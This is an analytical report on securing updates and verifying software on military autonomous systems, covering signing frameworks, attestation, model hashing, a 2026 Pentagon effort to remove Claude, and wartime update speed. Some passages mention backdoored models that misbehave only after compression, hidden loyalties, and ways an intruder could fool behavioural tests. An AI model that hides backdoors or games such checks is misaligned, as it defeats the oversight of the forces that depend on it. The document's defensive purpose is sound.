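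CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the intruders avoided notice. Their program checked every second whether SolarWinds' build server was turning Orion's source code into a finished product. When it was, the program swapped one source file for a malicious version, waited for the build to finish and put the original back, so a developer who opened the file afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

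Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received a compromised update. The company estimated that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them, and a U.S. official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. Nobody found evidence of the campaign until November 2020.

Requiring more signatures would not have helped if every signer had trusted the same build server. Samuel and colleagues assume that the developer's internal processes are secure, so their design doesn't address this attack. A tool called in-toto checks that an authorized party carried out each step of production, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). But at SolarWinds the authorized server made the malicious file, so in-toto's records might have looked normal. If a second organization had built Orion from the same source code on its own machines, as the Air Force's nuclear analysts do, it would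 probably have got a different hash.

SolarWinds also had trouble revoking its signing certificate after the attack. Its *New digital certificate* said that the company would revoke the certificate on 8 March 2021, about three months after the attack became public, and that this might disrupt other products signed with it. A force that used one key for its camera models and its radios could face the same problem, so each system should have its own key.

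### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework assuming that somebody will eventually steal a key. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The device downloads a signed list from each role and checks all four lists before it accepts a file.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
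| Root | The list of keys that devices trust for every role | Everything, by naming new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that devices may install | Nothing |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Nothing |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hide new updates for a while |

The table applies to a thief who can also intercept what the boats download. To install malicious software without the root keys, the thief would need the keys for all three other roles. The Update Framework recommends keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. The timestamp key has to stay online because a computer uses it automatically, so the designers gave it very little power.

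Version numbers stop an enemy from replaying an old update. Suppose the old camera model mistakes a ferry for an attack craft, and an enemy sends the boats last month's lists to make them reinstall that model. The signatures are genuine, but each boat stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. If the force itself wants the old model back, it signs a new list with a higher number that names the old file.

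An enemy could also use version numbers to block updates. If it stole the snapshot and timestamp keys, it could sign lists numbered in the billions, and every genuine list afterwards would look old. To recover, the root keyholders name new keys for those two roles, and the boats then discard the version numbers they had stored for the snapshot and timestamp lists.

Expiry dates limit how long an enemy can withhold a new version by resending the latest lists the boats have. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, from a foundation for open-source financial software, sets maximum lifetimes of 24 hours for the timestamp, seven days for the snapshot, 30 days for targets and 366 days for the root. An enemy without any keys could then hide an update for at most 24 hours before the boats noticed a problem. Stealing the timestamp key would extend this to seven days, and stealing the snapshot key as well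 would extend it to 30 days.

The snapshot also prevents an enemy from mixing files from different releases. In the harbour fleet, combining the new camera model with the old rules file could be dangerous even though both are genuine, because retraining can change what a score of 0.95 means.

Uptane adapts the framework for vehicles, and its standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses. A manufacturer needs to send different files to different vehicles, which normally means keeping powerful keys online. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that Uptane solves this problem with two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys to sign every available update, and the director repository uses online keys to choose which updates each vehicle should install. A vehicle needs matching information from both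 to install an update.

An intruder who took over the director could send only files that the image repository had signed. This protects a car well, but a military force may have signed target libraries for several theatres. The intruder might send the harbour boats a library written for a war zone, where any fast unidentified vessel counts as hostile. Each file should therefore name the place and mission it is for, and the boat's program should check both.

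### Five keyholders

Suppose the naval service, the defence ministry, the test authority, the legal office and the supplier each hold one targets key for the harbour fleet, and the boats require three of the five signatures. Any of the ten possible groups of three can release an update. Blocking an update also takes three holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign.

| Signatures required | Holders needed to block | Chance that too few can sign |
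|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% |

The last column assumes that each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance, an invented figure, of being out of reach on a given day. Requiring three of the five holders to sign seems a reasonable compromise, but it also matters which three sign. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the ministry, so they could release an update without civilian approval. The service, the ministry and the supplier could together release one that neither the testers nor the lawyers had accepted.

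Uptane's standard lets a repository require signatures from particular roles. If the boats required the test authority, the legal office and any one of the others to sign, only three combinations of three offices could release an update. But either of the two required offices could then block every update by refusing to sign or by losing its key. To guard against lost keys, each office could give keys to several of its staff and require only one of their signatures.

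The supplier's signature counts for less as an approval because the supplier usually made the file. But with only one of the five keys, the supplier cannot block the reinstallation of an old version during a contract dispute.

Requiring several keys protects less when the keyholders share a superior, as is also true of reviewers of training changes. A minister who can dismiss the heads of the test authority and the legal office may effectively control three keys. Storing several keys in the same safe is little better than having one key. Holders who sign whatever hash the service emails them add almost no protection, so each office should compute the update's hash on its own computer and compare it with the one the board approved.

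Three holders could also secretly sign a special version for a single boat. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes how to prevent this by having devices reject a file unless many outside witnesses have also signed it. The witnesses make it very hard to release a file in secret, though their signatures don't mean they approve it. An inspector general could be a witness and would need to see only the file's hash.

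The framework attaches a separate signature for each holder, so the boat can record who signed. *TALUS* (2026) proposes a way for several holders to jointly produce one ordinary signature of a type designed to withstand quantum computers. This would suit devices that can check only one signature, but it would not show which three holders signed, so the force would need a separate log. The method is also very new, and another researcher found two ways to recover the secret key in an earlier version.

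If an attack on the capital kills two holders and destroys their keys, the remaining three can still release updates, but all three must sign. On the same invented figure, the chance that at least one of them is out of reach on any given day would be 27 per cent. Naming replacements quickly is safer than lowering the requirement to two, which would make updates easier to release but would also reward an enemy who had killed the holders to bring that about.

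The dismissal of two keyholders can be worse than their deaths because they may keep copies of their keys. The boats would keep accepting their signatures until a new root list arrived, so two angry former officials would need only one serving accomplice and the less protected snapshot and timestamp keys to sign a release. The root keyholders, who choose the replacements in the framework, would also gain two of the three signatures needed for a release.

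### Who can replace the root key

Root keyholders don't have to sign updates, but they decide whose signatures count. If the supplier held the only root key, it could sign a new list replacing all five of the fleet's keyholders with its own staff, and the boats would accept it.

A larger and mostly different group should hold the root keys. If the same five people held them with the same threshold of three, any three who agreed once could sign a root list that removed the other two, and they would then control every later release. With seven holders and a threshold of five, for example, any three could block a takeover, and the fleet could still replace keys after losing two holders.

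To change the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign the new list. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, the change needs signatures from at least two old keys and three new ones. This stops an outsider from declaring a new root, but it also lets outgoing holders block their lawfully appointed successors. The government would then have to load the new root list onto each boat by hand, which would give the depot technicians a great deal of power.

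According to *ASSURED* (2018), devices need to receive the original list of trusted root keys separately from ordinary updates, for instance during manufacture. If the factory loads the supplier's root keys, the navy should replace them when it accepts the boat. It can then check that the boat rejects a harmless test file released under the supplier's old keys.

The program that checks signatures is itself software, so if the supplier keeps the key that authorizes the boat's start-up software, the supplier could install a new checking program that trusts a different root. Staff need to trace control down to the hardware before they can say who ultimately controls updates.

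If thieves steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines, and considers safe recovery "nearly impossible". The hardware may make recovery even harder. *T-Edge* (2024) points out that nobody can revoke a device's basic secret after a theft if it is stored in one-time fuses with no spares. Battery-backed memory allows the secret to be replaced, but whoever runs the replacement service may then also have final control.

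### Units cut off from the network

Expiry dates are awkward for a force that expects jamming. If the boats shut down whenever a list expired, an enemy could disable them by jamming their radios for 24 hours. Even when discussing ordinary software, Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular renewals that expiry dates require "by far the most controversial part" of the framework.

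Under the framework, a device that finds an expired list abandons the update and reports a possible attack, but keeps running its installed software. This is the right choice for a boat in combat. Its operators should still get a warning, because headquarters may have sent a correction that the boat never received. The rules file has a separate expiry date, after which the boats lose permission to fire.

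A cut-off boat can still receive updates by hand. The signatures protect the file however it travels, and Uptane's standard covers manufacturers mailing USB drives to car owners. A courier would bring the new model with a fresh set of lists. If the boat has been in storage for two years, the drive must also contain every root list issued in that time, because the boat verifies each one using the list before it.

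The fleet could keep a timestamp key on its flagship so that updates don't depend on daily contact with the capital. An enemy who captured this key could hide updates for a time but could not create one. The snapshot and targets lists would also need longer lifetimes, perhaps 90 days, which would give an enemy who stole the keys more time to withhold a correction.

Some programs may turn off the expiry check. A software library documented on docs.rs has a setting for this, labelled "Unsafe", with a warning that expiry dates limit replay attacks. An engineer might use it to update one isolated boat and forget to turn the check back on, so changing the setting should require the board's approval, like any other configuration change.

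Expiry also depends on a reliable clock. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that a unit whose clock is too far ahead may stop receiving updates. An enemy could cause this by faking satellite time signals to move a boat's clock forward a year. Moving the clock back could make expired lists look current, but the boat can limit this by rejecting any time earlier than the latest one it has seen in a signed list.

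### Captured machines and coalition partners

Some machines need secret keys as well as a public key, for example to decrypt updates or report their status. An enemy who captures a drone can't sign anything with its public key, but could misuse any secret keys it holds. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* recommends a unique signing key for each unit. If all 240 drones in a fleet shared one secret key, an enemy who extracted it from a wreck could impersonate any of them.

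Cheap drones are harder to protect because they may lack the computing power for these checks. According to *CASU* (2022), The Update Framework and Uptane are too demanding for the simplest devices. A designer might instead give the drone and headquarters the same secret key, which takes less computing. But anyone who can use that key to check an update can also use it to forge one, so every drone would need a different key.

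An enemy can also study the software in a captured machine. By comparing successive versions, it might find the fault that the latest update fixed and attack machines that haven't yet received the update. When a drone goes missing, staff should remove it from the director repository's records so that it receives no more updates meant only for that drone.

Coalition partners may want to share updates without giving each other control. One of The Update Framework's proposals would let a system require several repositories to agree on a file before installing it. An Australian boat could be set to accept an American target library only if an Australian repository had signed the same hash. The Americans could still withhold a new library but could not install one without Australian approval.

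### Keys for configuration files and prompts

The framework can deliver any kind of file, so a force can sign its configuration files, target libraries and system prompts the same way it signs code and weights. It should do so for every file that affects the use of force. If the camera model needs three signatures but a technician can edit the identification threshold without any, an attacker will probably change the threshold instead.

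The targets role can delegate, which means it lets another key sign certain files only. A fleet commander might get a key for the local rules file, to tighten the rules without waiting for the five offices. But a valid signature doesn't show whether a change from 0.95 to 0.92 is stricter or looser, so the boat's program has to compare the new values with the approved ones and reject any that are looser. Files that set the outer limits should require the ministry's signature.

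The server that runs the language model has to reject unsigned prompts. The code that assembles the prompts needs a signature too, since xAI blamed the second Grok incident on code rather than the prompt. If the supplier runs the server, it also controls the signature check, so the force would have to take the supplier's word that the check was still on.

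## Checking what fielded systems are running

A boat checks the signature on an update when it installs the file, so the check doesn't catch later changes, such as a technician restoring an old copy from a USB drive or an intruder altering the model in the boat's memory. Headquarters could request the boat's version number, but altered software can send a false one. Attestation avoids this problem by having a small, protected part of the hardware report on the rest of the system.

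### How a distant machine reports on itself

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, sets out the usual roles. The attester is the machine that must report what it is running, here a boat. A verifier assesses the boat's report, and a relying party acts on that assessment, as a shore station does when it lets the boat join a patrol. An endorser, often the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider supplies the list of approved hashes. Manufacturers often supply this list too, but in the harbour fleet the program office should do so, because the list is the baseline.

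The check has five steps.

1. At start-up, code in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the operating system, which hashes the boat's programs, settings and model.
2. A security chip adds each hash to a running record: new record = hash(old record, latest hash). Software can add to the record but can't set it to a chosen value, so an altered program cannot remove the entry that an earlier program made about it.
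3. The verifier sends the boat a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the record and the random number with a key that never leaves the hardware.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with the approved list.

Without the random number, an altered boat could answer with a copy of last week's honest report.

A boat contains several computers, and perhaps only one of them can communicate with the shore. Birkholz and colleagues describe a lead attester that collects the other computers' reports and sends them together. If the lead attester omitted the camera computer's report, a boat with an altered model could still pass. The approved list can contain ranges as well as exact values, which suits settings that a commander may tighten. If the boat reports the threshold along with the file's hash, the verifier can accept any threshold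 of 0.95 or higher.

The boat can also get a signed result from the verifier and show it to others later. This suits a fleet that expects jamming, because a result obtained in port can still be used at sea, though it becomes weaker evidence of the boat's current state as time passes. Alternatively, the shore station can forward the boat's report to the verifier for each check. Either way, the boat should send its report only after the verifier has proved its identity, since an enemy could use a list of software versions to find boats that still have a known fault.

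Few relying parties could judge all this evidence themselves. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a draft format for publishing approved values, which would let one verifier work with equipment from many manufacturers.

### Hashing an AI model

A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At 2 gigabytes a second, the boat's computer needs 70 seconds just to read it. That delay is acceptable in port but not for a drone that has to restart in flight. A camera model is usually much smaller, and one with 50 million weights would take about a twentieth of a second to read.

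Engineers can avoid rereading a large model for every check by dividing it into one-megabyte blocks, hashing each block and then hashing the list of hashes. The verifier can ask for a random 1 per cent of the 140,000 blocks, which takes 0.7 seconds. An alteration spread over 500 blocks would escape this check about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). An alteration to a single block would escape 99 per cent of the time, so the verifier should ask for different blocks each time until it has covered them all. The hashing program must also read the memory that the model runs from. Otherwise an intruder could keep a clean copy on the disk for inspection and run a different one.

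Compression complicates the approved list because it changes a model's hash. To fit a model on a smaller computer, engineers often round its weights, so that 0.7368 might become 0.75. At half a byte per weight, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to 35 gigabytes, and nobody can tell from the hashes that the two files are related. The program office should make the compressed copies itself and add each one's hash to the list. With three types of processor and two levels of compression, one release could need six approved hashes.

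Each compressed copy of a model needs its own tests too. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can train a language model to behave well at full precision and badly after compression, so testers who examined only the full-precision model would approve it.

The weights are only part of what determines a language model's answers, so the report has to cover several other things.

| Component | How it could change the model's behaviour | How to measure it |
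|---|---|---|
| Add-on weights | A small extra file retrains the model in effect, while the main file keeps its approved hash | Hash both files and approve them as a pair |
| System prompt | One sentence removes a class of vessel from the summaries | Hash the complete text that the model receives before each request |
| Retrieved documents | A false intelligence report, which the program looks up and adds to the request, misleads the model | Check each document's signature and log its hash |
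| Program that runs the model | A lower limit on input length cuts off the end of every report | Hash the program and its settings |

The documents are the hardest to control because new ones may arrive every hour, and nobody can approve their hashes in advance. A signature shows which office supplied a document, and the log lets investigators reconstruct what input the model had received before it produced a bad answer.

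### AI processors and hosted models

A computer that runs a large model usually has a separate AI processor, and the main processor sends the weights to it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, can sign a report on its own firmware and security settings. That report does not identify the weights, so software on the main processor has to hash them, and the main processor's hardware has to sign a second report identifying that software. The verifier needs both reports, as well as proof that they come from the same machine. Many small drones have no equivalent protection on their AI chips.

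Attestation is potentially most useful for a model on the supplier's servers, like the one that summarizes reports for the drone units' command posts. The force would no longer have to take the supplier's word for which weights and prompt the server had loaded. However, the supplier has physical access to the server. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the key that an Intel processor used to prove it was genuine. Anyone with such a key could forge attestation reports. An enemy who captured a drone would have the same kind of physical access.

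Attestation can also give a supplier more power. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that protects its model by sending the decryption key only to devices that pass a check, which would stop a thief from running a stolen model. But if the harbour boats needed that key at every start, the manufacturer could disable them by withholding it, even though the force held the weights. A buyer that accepts this protection should run the key service itself.

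### Identifying a model by its answers

If a force can't get a trustworthy hash, it can give the fielded model and the approved one the same prompts and compare their answers. If an altered model answers 1 per cent of prompts differently, a test of 299 prompts has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of finding at least one difference.

The comparison is harder in practice because unaltered copies also differ slightly. Different chips round numbers differently, and many language models choose their words partly at random. In a hypothetical case, an unaltered copy on a different chip answers 0.5 per cent of prompts differently, while an altered copy answers 1.5 per cent differently. If testers put 1,000 prompts to each unit and flag any unit with ten or more differences, they would miss about 7 per cent of altered copies and wrongly flag about 3 per cent of unaltered ones, or about 60 in a fleet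 of 2,000 unaltered units.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried a statistical version of this test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With about ten samples per prompt, it caught a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some of those companies may have compressed the model to save money, but a military buyer would still want to know.

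Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that tests based only on a model's text output had limited success detecting compressed copies and services that sent only some requests to a substitute model. Tests work better when they can use the probability the model gives each possible next word. Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that these probabilities could reveal as little as one step of further training. However, a supplier may decline to provide them.

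Behavioural tests miss a backdoor unless one of the test prompts contains its trigger. An intruder could also recognize the prompts and send them to a clean copy of the model, so testers should keep them secret, change them often and make them look like ordinary work. A hash of the system's files is better evidence wherever the force controls the hardware. Even there, an occasional behavioural test is worthwhile because it can reveal a problem outside the files, such as a scratched camera lens.

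### Sampling a fleet

A verifier can check every connected machine remotely, but finding out whether someone has tampered with the hardware requires opening the machine. An inspector might remove the storage drive, read it on a separate computer and look for a replaced chip. Inspecting a whole fleet this way would take too long, so inspectors need to choose a sample of machines.

In a fleet of 2,000 units, 20 of them altered, inspectors who open 277 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The chance that they miss a particular altered unit is 1,723 ÷ 2,000, or about 86 per cent. To miss all 20, they have to be unlucky 20 times:

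(1,723 ÷ 2,000) × (1,722 ÷ 1,999) × … × (1,704 ÷ 1,981) ≈ 5 per cent

This assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered unit. If they recognize only 80 per cent of altered units, the sample has to grow to about 350.

The sample works because inspectors can discover the plot by finding any one of the 20 units the plotter needs. If the plotter needs only the three boats that guard the harbour mouth on a particular night, 277 inspections would find at least one of them just 36 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take 1,263 inspections, well over half the fleet.

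Inspectors should open every unit whose position is critical, such as those near the seat of government, those that relay orders to other units and those that guard the only entrance to a port. They can sample the rest. Someone outside the fleet should draw the sample and announce it at the last moment, because a technician with a day's warning could restore the approved software before the inspection. Inspectors should also check any unit that is moving into a critical position, such as a boat joining the harbour-mouth patrol, before it starts work there.

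### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, shows how hard it is to find out what software a large organization is running. It was hard even though the department knew the product's name, nobody was disguising it, and officials had the authority to order its removal.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the order on 6 March. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for a mission-critical activity with no viable alternative. The requesting office also had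 to submit a plan to reduce the risk.

The order passed slowly down the hierarchy. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second, nearly identical memo of 2 April that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline from 2 to 29 September. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products, report back by 1 August and finish removing them by 1 September.

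Contractors reported through a web form. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, said that companies would have to "assess reliance, scrub supply chains, attest to compliance", according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). Here, attesting means giving one's word, without verification by a chip. An honest company could easily report wrongly, because software firms build on one another's products. Breaking Defense points out that users may not realize an application relies on Anthropic.

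Some people also had reasons to delay. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, found staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the order allowed. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but rewiring what people have built around it is harder.

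In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency is part of the Defense Department, so the department had kept using at least one of the company's models for about three months after the order, possibly under an exemption.

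At a conference on 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. This estimate can cover only the uses that somebody has found. An official at the same conference said that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This private use may be entirely proper, but a search of military networks would not detect it.

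Accounts from October conflict. In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 26 October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was "far from clear" the military had ended its reliance on the company's technology. The news reports they link to about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they are weak evidence about October, but the spokesperson gave no evidence for the department's claim. On 20 November, a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker. He also ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, but his denial was still narrower than the spokesperson's October statement.

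The department has probably removed Claude from its main classified systems. Nobody outside the department can tell whether it has removed every copy, and the department may not know either. A search for hashes would find weights on its own servers, but not a contractor's product that sends requests to Claude over a network, or code that Claude wrote. Whether that code counts as one of Anthropic's products is debatable.

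Under the order, thousands of people had to show that Claude was absent. If the department had required proof that every server ran only approved software, and its network had blocked unapproved outside services, it could have removed Claude from a trial copy of the approved-software list and seen which systems failed. It would have needed a trial copy because the military was using Claude in the war with Iran at the time, and changing the real list might have stopped work mid-operation. The list should also include any exemptions, with expiry dates, so that staff can tell a permitted copy of a program from a forgotten one.

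### What a correct report can miss

A verifier has to trust whoever made the chip. If the manufacturer, or a government with power over it, certified a false key, an altered boat could send reports that pass every check. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that owners can run their own endorser and accept only the devices they own. This would stop an enemy from passing off another machine as one of the fleet's boats, but the owner would still depend on the chip working as its maker claims.

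The start-up record also goes out of date. If a boat starts on Monday and an intruder takes over its navigation program on Tuesday through a flaw in the radio software, Wednesday's report will be fresh and correctly signed but will still describe the software as it was on Monday. Regular restarts and repeated checks of the model's blocks in memory shorten this gap, but the verifier learns nothing from either while a boat is out of contact.

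Attestation can only show that a boat has the approved files, so it can't detect software that was subverted before approval, such as SolarWinds' malicious update or a model with a hidden loyalty that testers missed. Its value therefore depends on how well the software was protected and tested before approval.

Anyone who can edit the approved list can make an altered boat pass or an unaltered one fail. The list therefore needs the same signatures as an update, and the verifier should attest to another computer. An office other than the one that releases updates should run the verifier.

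### When a check fails in combat

Attestation can fail because the verifier rejects the boat's report, the relying party rejects the verifier's result, or the boat can't reach the verifier. In peacetime, the shore station can refuse the boat in each case and send a technician. During an attack, a failed attestation may mean tampering, but it may equally mean jamming, battle damage or a missed update. Commanders should decide beforehand how to respond, as in this example for the harbour boats.

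| What happens | What the boat should do |
|---|---|
| No contact with the verifier | Keep fighting on the last good result for up to 72 hours, then only return fire |
| Mismatch in a part that can't affect the weapon | Carry on and report it |
| Mismatch in a part that can affect the weapon | Stop automatic fire, reload the approved copy from read-only memory and check again |
| The same mismatch after reloading | Lock the weapon and go to a preset mooring |
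| Many boats fail at once | Stay in service, with an operator approving each shot, while staff compare the approved list with a second copy |

The last row covers the case where a clerk has entered the wrong hash or an enemy has gained access to the verifier. If every failed check locked the weapon automatically, either the mistake or the intrusion could disarm the fleet.

An altered boat might ignore the instruction to stop firing, so the lock should be a separate circuit between the computer and the weapon that allows firing only while the circuit holds a valid result or a signed code from the operator. The circuit should be simple enough for engineers to check completely and should accept no updates over the network. The 72-hour limit is a compromise, because a longer period gives an intruder more time to use an altered boat, while a shorter one lets an enemy disarm the fleet sooner by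 jamming it.

False alarms are another reason to repeat a failed check before locking anything. If 2,000 boats each run an hourly check during a ten-day battle, they run 480,000 checks. With one false alarm in 10,000, about 48 of those checks would fail on boats running the approved software, while their crews ashore need them for the battle.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device if it stops receiving fresh proof that the device is healthy. This works well against malicious software that blocks updates. In the harbour, however, an enemy with a jammer could make the boats restart repeatedly, and any that carried the 140-gigabyte model would spend at least 70 seconds reloading it each time.

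Locking the weapon is the right final response for boats that patrol an approach, because the force loses the use of only one boat if the lock is a mistake. That response may be wrong for a missile defence battery that protects a city. If the battery's classification software failed the check during a raid, shutting the battery down could kill far more people than letting it continue, so the crew should be able to keep firing by hand, using a second radar to confirm each target.

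## Changing software quickly in wartime

Testing, reviewing, signing and delivering an update all take time, and in a war people may die while they wait for a correction. A force therefore needs a faster procedure for emergencies, but anyone who wants to avoid the ordinary checks will also want to use it.

### The late correction at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

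The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and converting the count for use in calculations introduced an error of just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After the radar first detected a missile, the computer used the time to predict where to look for it next. The error grew the longer the battery ran without a restart, so the search area drifted further from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
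|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

At about 20 hours the missile fell outside the search area altogether. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the drift shifted the search area by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, which it would reach after 20 hours at the same rate. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long and did not calculate the limit. They released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the time it took to arrange transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), citing Army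 documents, reports that a corrected tape was in Saudi Arabia by 24 February but that nobody installed it in this battery until after the attack.

Although this is one of the strongest historical cases for speed, faster approval would not have saved the soldiers, because the office had approved the correction nine days before they died. Sending signed updates by radio might have saved them, and so might a clearer warning. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so the office could have told users to restart every eight hours without waiting for new software.

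### Update cycles in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine suggests that a force may need such corrections constantly. Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO* reports a 2025 estimate by Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organization, that both sides develop new drones and new defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months. A force that took six months to authorize each change would fall two to 13 cycles behind.

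Radio frequencies are one example. A Ukrainian electronic warfare officer who goes by Istek told Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) that his unit had been hit by a drone it couldn't jam. They examined the drone's chip and found that it supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 MHz. The Russians were perhaps flying on 700 or 900 MHz at the time, but an update could move them elsewhere in that range, making a jammer built for the old frequencies useless. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control software that shows operators when someone is jamming them and lets them change frequency themselves, without a new software release.

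The Australian Army Research Centre concludes from the war in Ukraine that countries willing to innovate faster are best placed to keep their edge. That is probably right, but many of the changes there are to hardware. Ukrainian drones used thermal cameras to cope with winter fog, and Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reports that Russian drones were due to get new anti-jamming antennas. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer Russian drones. Ukraine needed better interceptors and factories to make them, and changing how software updates are approved would not have provided either.

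The best-supported software changes tend to involve radio links. Changing a drone's frequency keeps it flying without affecting whom it attacks. The Ukrainian experience therefore gives good reason to let units change radio settings quickly, but less reason to let them change a target library or retrain a model just as fast.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth argued for speed much more broadly in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

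The strategy requires the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a model. It also lets a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers", and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

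Hegseth has a good point. An outdated model can also get people killed, and a tester is much less likely to be blamed for delaying a correction than for passing a faulty update. But he stated a general rule, and whether delay is worse than a defect depends on the update. If a model drafts supply forms, a month's delay is a minor inconvenience and a defect does little more harm. With a model that picks targets, delay and defects could both do serious harm, and either could be worse.

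Practice has lagged behind the strategy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal only on 31 August, nearly eight months after the memorandum. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* adds that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. The article welcomes the removal of old barriers as long overdue, but argues that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". Hegseth had cut the staff of the independent operational test office roughly in half in May 2025. A waiver lets an update skip the tests those staff would have run, but it doesn't remove defects from the software.

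### A fast release that went wrong

CrowdStrike, a security company, makes a program called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows and watches for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file to help Falcon recognize new methods of attack. Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

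Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later, but could not repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows copies of Falcon to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the 21 fields defined for this type of file and the 20 values that Falcon supplied to compare with them. In the tests, and in four earlier releases, the 21st field accepted anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. When one of the new entries required a particular value there, Falcon tried to read it, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The automatic check had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 values.

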